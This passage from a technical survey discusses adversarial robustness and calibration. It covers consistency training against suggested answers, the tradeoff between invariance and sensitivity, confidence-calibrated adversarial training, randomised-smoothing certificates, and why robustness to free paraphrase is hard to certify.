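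In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether robustness to suggested answers carries over to paraphrases, and found that it did not. They trained GPT-3.5 to give the same reasoning with and without a suggested answer, then asked it 600 questions, each paraphrased ten ways. They used entropy to measure how much its answers varied; an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit.

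The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for a control model. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits on the same test, so there was room to improve. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer models might transfer more.

Many experiments test a model only on the kind of change it was trained on, so a good result may reflect familiarity with that change rather than broader robustness. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), for example, covers six base models with 14 fine-tuned versions of each. When a version was trained on one type of perturbation, the researchers tested it on clean inputs and on inputs with the matching level of perturbation.

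### When a small change alters the answer

All this training teaches a model to ignore changes, but some small changes alter the correct answer. In the baker problem, reducing the number of \$2 rolls sold from 15 to 12 lowers the answer from \$30 to \$24.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of error. A model makes a sensitivity error when its prediction changes even though the correct label hasn't, and an invariance error when its prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

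A model can make two kinds of error: changing its answer when the meaning of the input stays the same, and keeping its answer when the meaning changes. Training a model to be stable within a limit on the size of a change can't prevent both if size and meaning don't match. With a limit of two characters, the model can still fail on a harmless paraphrase. If the limit is large enough to include the paraphrase, a model that is perfectly stable within it will still answer \$30 when the question is changed so that the baker sells 12 rolls.

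The team demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They altered 100 images to look more like a different digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, and asked people to label the results. Alterations made by software changed people's labels for 37% of the images, and those made by hand for 88%.

A classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of that size, measured against the original labels, agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by software and 12% of those altered by hand. These figures are close to the shares of altered images that people still gave their original labels. The proof was correct, but the classifier made errors because it kept its original predictions, as guaranteed, on images that people now labelled differently. Even classifiers that resisted only much smaller changes made more invariance errors than undefended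 ones.

The same conflict exists in language models. Efforts to make them resist a user's wrong suggestions also made them less willing to accept valid corrections. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026) reports that consistency training reduces a model's use of cues in general but doesn't teach it which cues deserve attention.

### Paired examples with different answers

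One way to address this problem is to also train on small edits that change the answer, each paired with its new answer. The training data could include the original problem, where the baker sells 15 rolls and the answer is \$30, a paraphrase with the same answer, and a version with 12 rolls and the answer \$24. A model can't get all three right by ignoring small edits or by changing its answer whenever the wording changes.

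CoIN, the contrastive method that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, applies this idea to a model's internal activations. It trains the model to give similar activations to prompts with the same meaning and different activations to similarly worded prompts with different meanings. CoIN had the highest average score of any method on Qwen3-8B (0.673) and the best worst-case score on Llama-3.1-8B. On the two small models, ordinary training on many templates did better.

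The activations suggest that the benefit was small because CoIN mostly taught the models to tell questions apart when the prompt included the correct answer. The team measured how much more similar the activations were for the same question in different templates than for different questions. With the correct answer added to the prompt, this difference on the test tasks was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with the other methods. Without the answer, at the end of the prompt where the model has to start its response, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and it had none on the Llama models.

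The team took CoIN's settings from earlier work without tuning them, so better settings might help. A larger limitation is that every test template kept the question's meaning, so the scores show whether CoIN reduced sensitivity errors but not whether it prevented invariance errors. Preventing invariance errors is the main reason to use pairs with different meanings. A suitable test would resemble Yang and Wang's pairs of sound and impossible engineering problems.

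The closest evidence on confidence comes from Damani and colleagues, whose model learned to lower its confidence when paragraphs were missing. But its training also rewarded accurate confidence, so the result doesn't show what paired examples would do alone.

### Teaching low confidence on attacked inputs

Standard adversarial training teaches a classifier to be highly confident in the correct label throughout a small region around each training image. Stutz and colleagues argue that this high confidence can't sensibly extend beyond the region, so an attacker can often find a confident error just outside it. Their method instead teaches the classifier to become less confident as the perturbation gets larger.

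Let $\lVert\delta\rVert$ be the size of the change, $\epsilon$ the largest size used in training, and $K$ the number of classes. The training target for the correct class is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1, \tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\epsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

and every other class gets $(1-\lambda)/K$. With $\rho = 10$, a value that the paper uses as an illustration, and two classes, the target falls quickly.

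| Size of the change, as a share of $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Target for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The training procedure searches for the change that produces the highest confidence in any wrong class, because such an error would pass a confidence threshold. Half of each batch is unaltered images, with full confidence as the target. In use, the system rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold set to reject at most 1% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly.

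The new targets also remove a contradiction in standard adversarial training. Suppose two images from different classes are exactly $\epsilon$ apart, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Standard training trains the classifier to be confident in both classes at each of these points, so the best classifier predicts the more common image's class at both and gets 30% of the data wrong. With the new targets, the classifier is no longer trained to be confident in either class under an attack of size $\epsilon$, so it can get both original images right.

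Stutz and colleagues measured the size of changes during training only by the largest change to any pixel. They report better robustness than standard adversarial training to larger changes, changes measured in other ways, and blur or noise. Accuracy on ordinary images was also better. They tested robustness with seven attacks for each type of change, including some designed to raise the model's confidence.

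These tests count an attack as failed if the system rejects the input, so the method doesn't necessarily recover the right answer. In the train example, it would prevent a confident error by lowering the confidence in "75" from 90% to about 50%. A user with a threshold of 80% would then check the answer.

Applying the same rule to language would be harder, because a harmless paraphrase can change much of the text, and the model should still be confident in its answer. The method therefore seems better suited to inputs that ordinary users rarely write, such as a string of trigger words found by a search. None of the language-model experiments above used targets of this kind.

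Standard adversarial training can harm calibration even without an attack. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured this on two image datasets, using attacks that change confidence but never the predicted label. The table gives ECE before any attack and after the most harmful one, with ImageNet pixels changed by at most 2/255.

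| Dataset | Training | ECE, no attack | ECE, most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training protected the network much better against attack but worsened its calibration on ordinary images. The network had become underconfident, since an attack that raised its confidence lowered its expected calibration error from 9.0% to 0.9%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training worsened calibration both on ordinary images and under attack.

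### Certified predictions and confidence

Tests against attacks show only that the attacks tried so far failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can succeed. For large image classifiers, the usual method is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and predicts the class that the classifier chooses most often. If that class wins a share of at least $p_A$, with $p_A$ above one half, the prediction can't change within the radius

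$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

The top class's share has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the lower bound $p_A$ in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and it doesn't show that the prediction is right. A wrong class predicted for 99% of the noisy copies gets the same radius as a right one with the same share.

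*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2020) extended the method to confidence, defined as either a class's average score over the noisy copies or its lead over the next class. The paper shows how to calculate a radius within which this confidence is certain to stay above a chosen level. An attacker can't push confidence in a correct prediction below that level with a change inside the radius, but a confident error will also persist there.

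Emde and colleagues used such limits to bound calibration over a whole set of predictions. Suppose each prediction is certain to stay the same and its confidence is certain to stay between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The Brier score is highest when confidence is as low as possible on right predictions and as high as possible on wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{i\ \text{right}} (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} u_i^2\Bigr)$$

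For example, a correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and a wrong one with confidence 0.6 have an average Brier score of 0.185. If an attack can lower the first confidence no further than 0.7 and raise the second no higher than 0.8, the average score is at most (0.09 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.365.

ECE is harder to bound, because a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin. The team used an approximate search over the ways predictions could be assigned to bins. The search may miss the worst case, so its result is an estimate of the highest possible ECE, not a guaranteed bound.

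| Work | What it certifies | For which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier's prediction for one image | Any change up to length $R$ |
| Kumar and colleagues | That confidence for one image stays above a chosen level | Any change up to the calculated length |
| Emde and colleagues, Brier score | A maximum over a set of images | Changes up to a stated length on every image |
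| Emde and colleagues, ECE | An approximate maximum over a set of images | Changes up to a stated length on every image |

More recent work still deals with images. *CalCErt* (2026) bounds calibration separately for each confidence bin in medical image classifiers and reports usable bounds across 11 tasks. It too covers only input changes of limited Euclidean length.

### Why free paraphrase is hard to certify

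These proofs need a precise set of allowed changes. A change to an image is a list of numbers to add to its pixels, so its size is easy to define. A paraphrase can replace, remove or reorder words, and no comparable measure of size separates rewordings that keep the meaning from those that change it.

For a short fixed list of synonyms, one could test every combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. If 20 words in a question each have three synonyms, there are 4²⁰ versions, or about 1.1 trillion. Even a proof that covered them all without testing each one would not apply to a sentence with a new structure or a word missing from the list.

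A guarantee that covers free paraphrase would need a rule that identifies every text with the same correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a closely related goal is as hard as the task itself. That goal is to find a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. With such a measure, one could classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labeled example.

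An imperfect checker, such as an entailment model or a model judge, avoids that problem but weakens the guarantee. The proof would cover every input the checker accepts, including any question it accepts by mistake after the correct answer has changed. For such a question, the proof would guarantee an invariance error, because the model's answer would stay the same.

A statistical bound is more realistic. If a model correctly answers 300 paraphrases of a question, drawn independently from one generator, we can be 95% confident that it errs on less than about 1% of that generator's paraphrases of the question. The bound doesn't apply to wordings the generator would never produce, or to a paraphrase an attacker has chosen because it causes an error.
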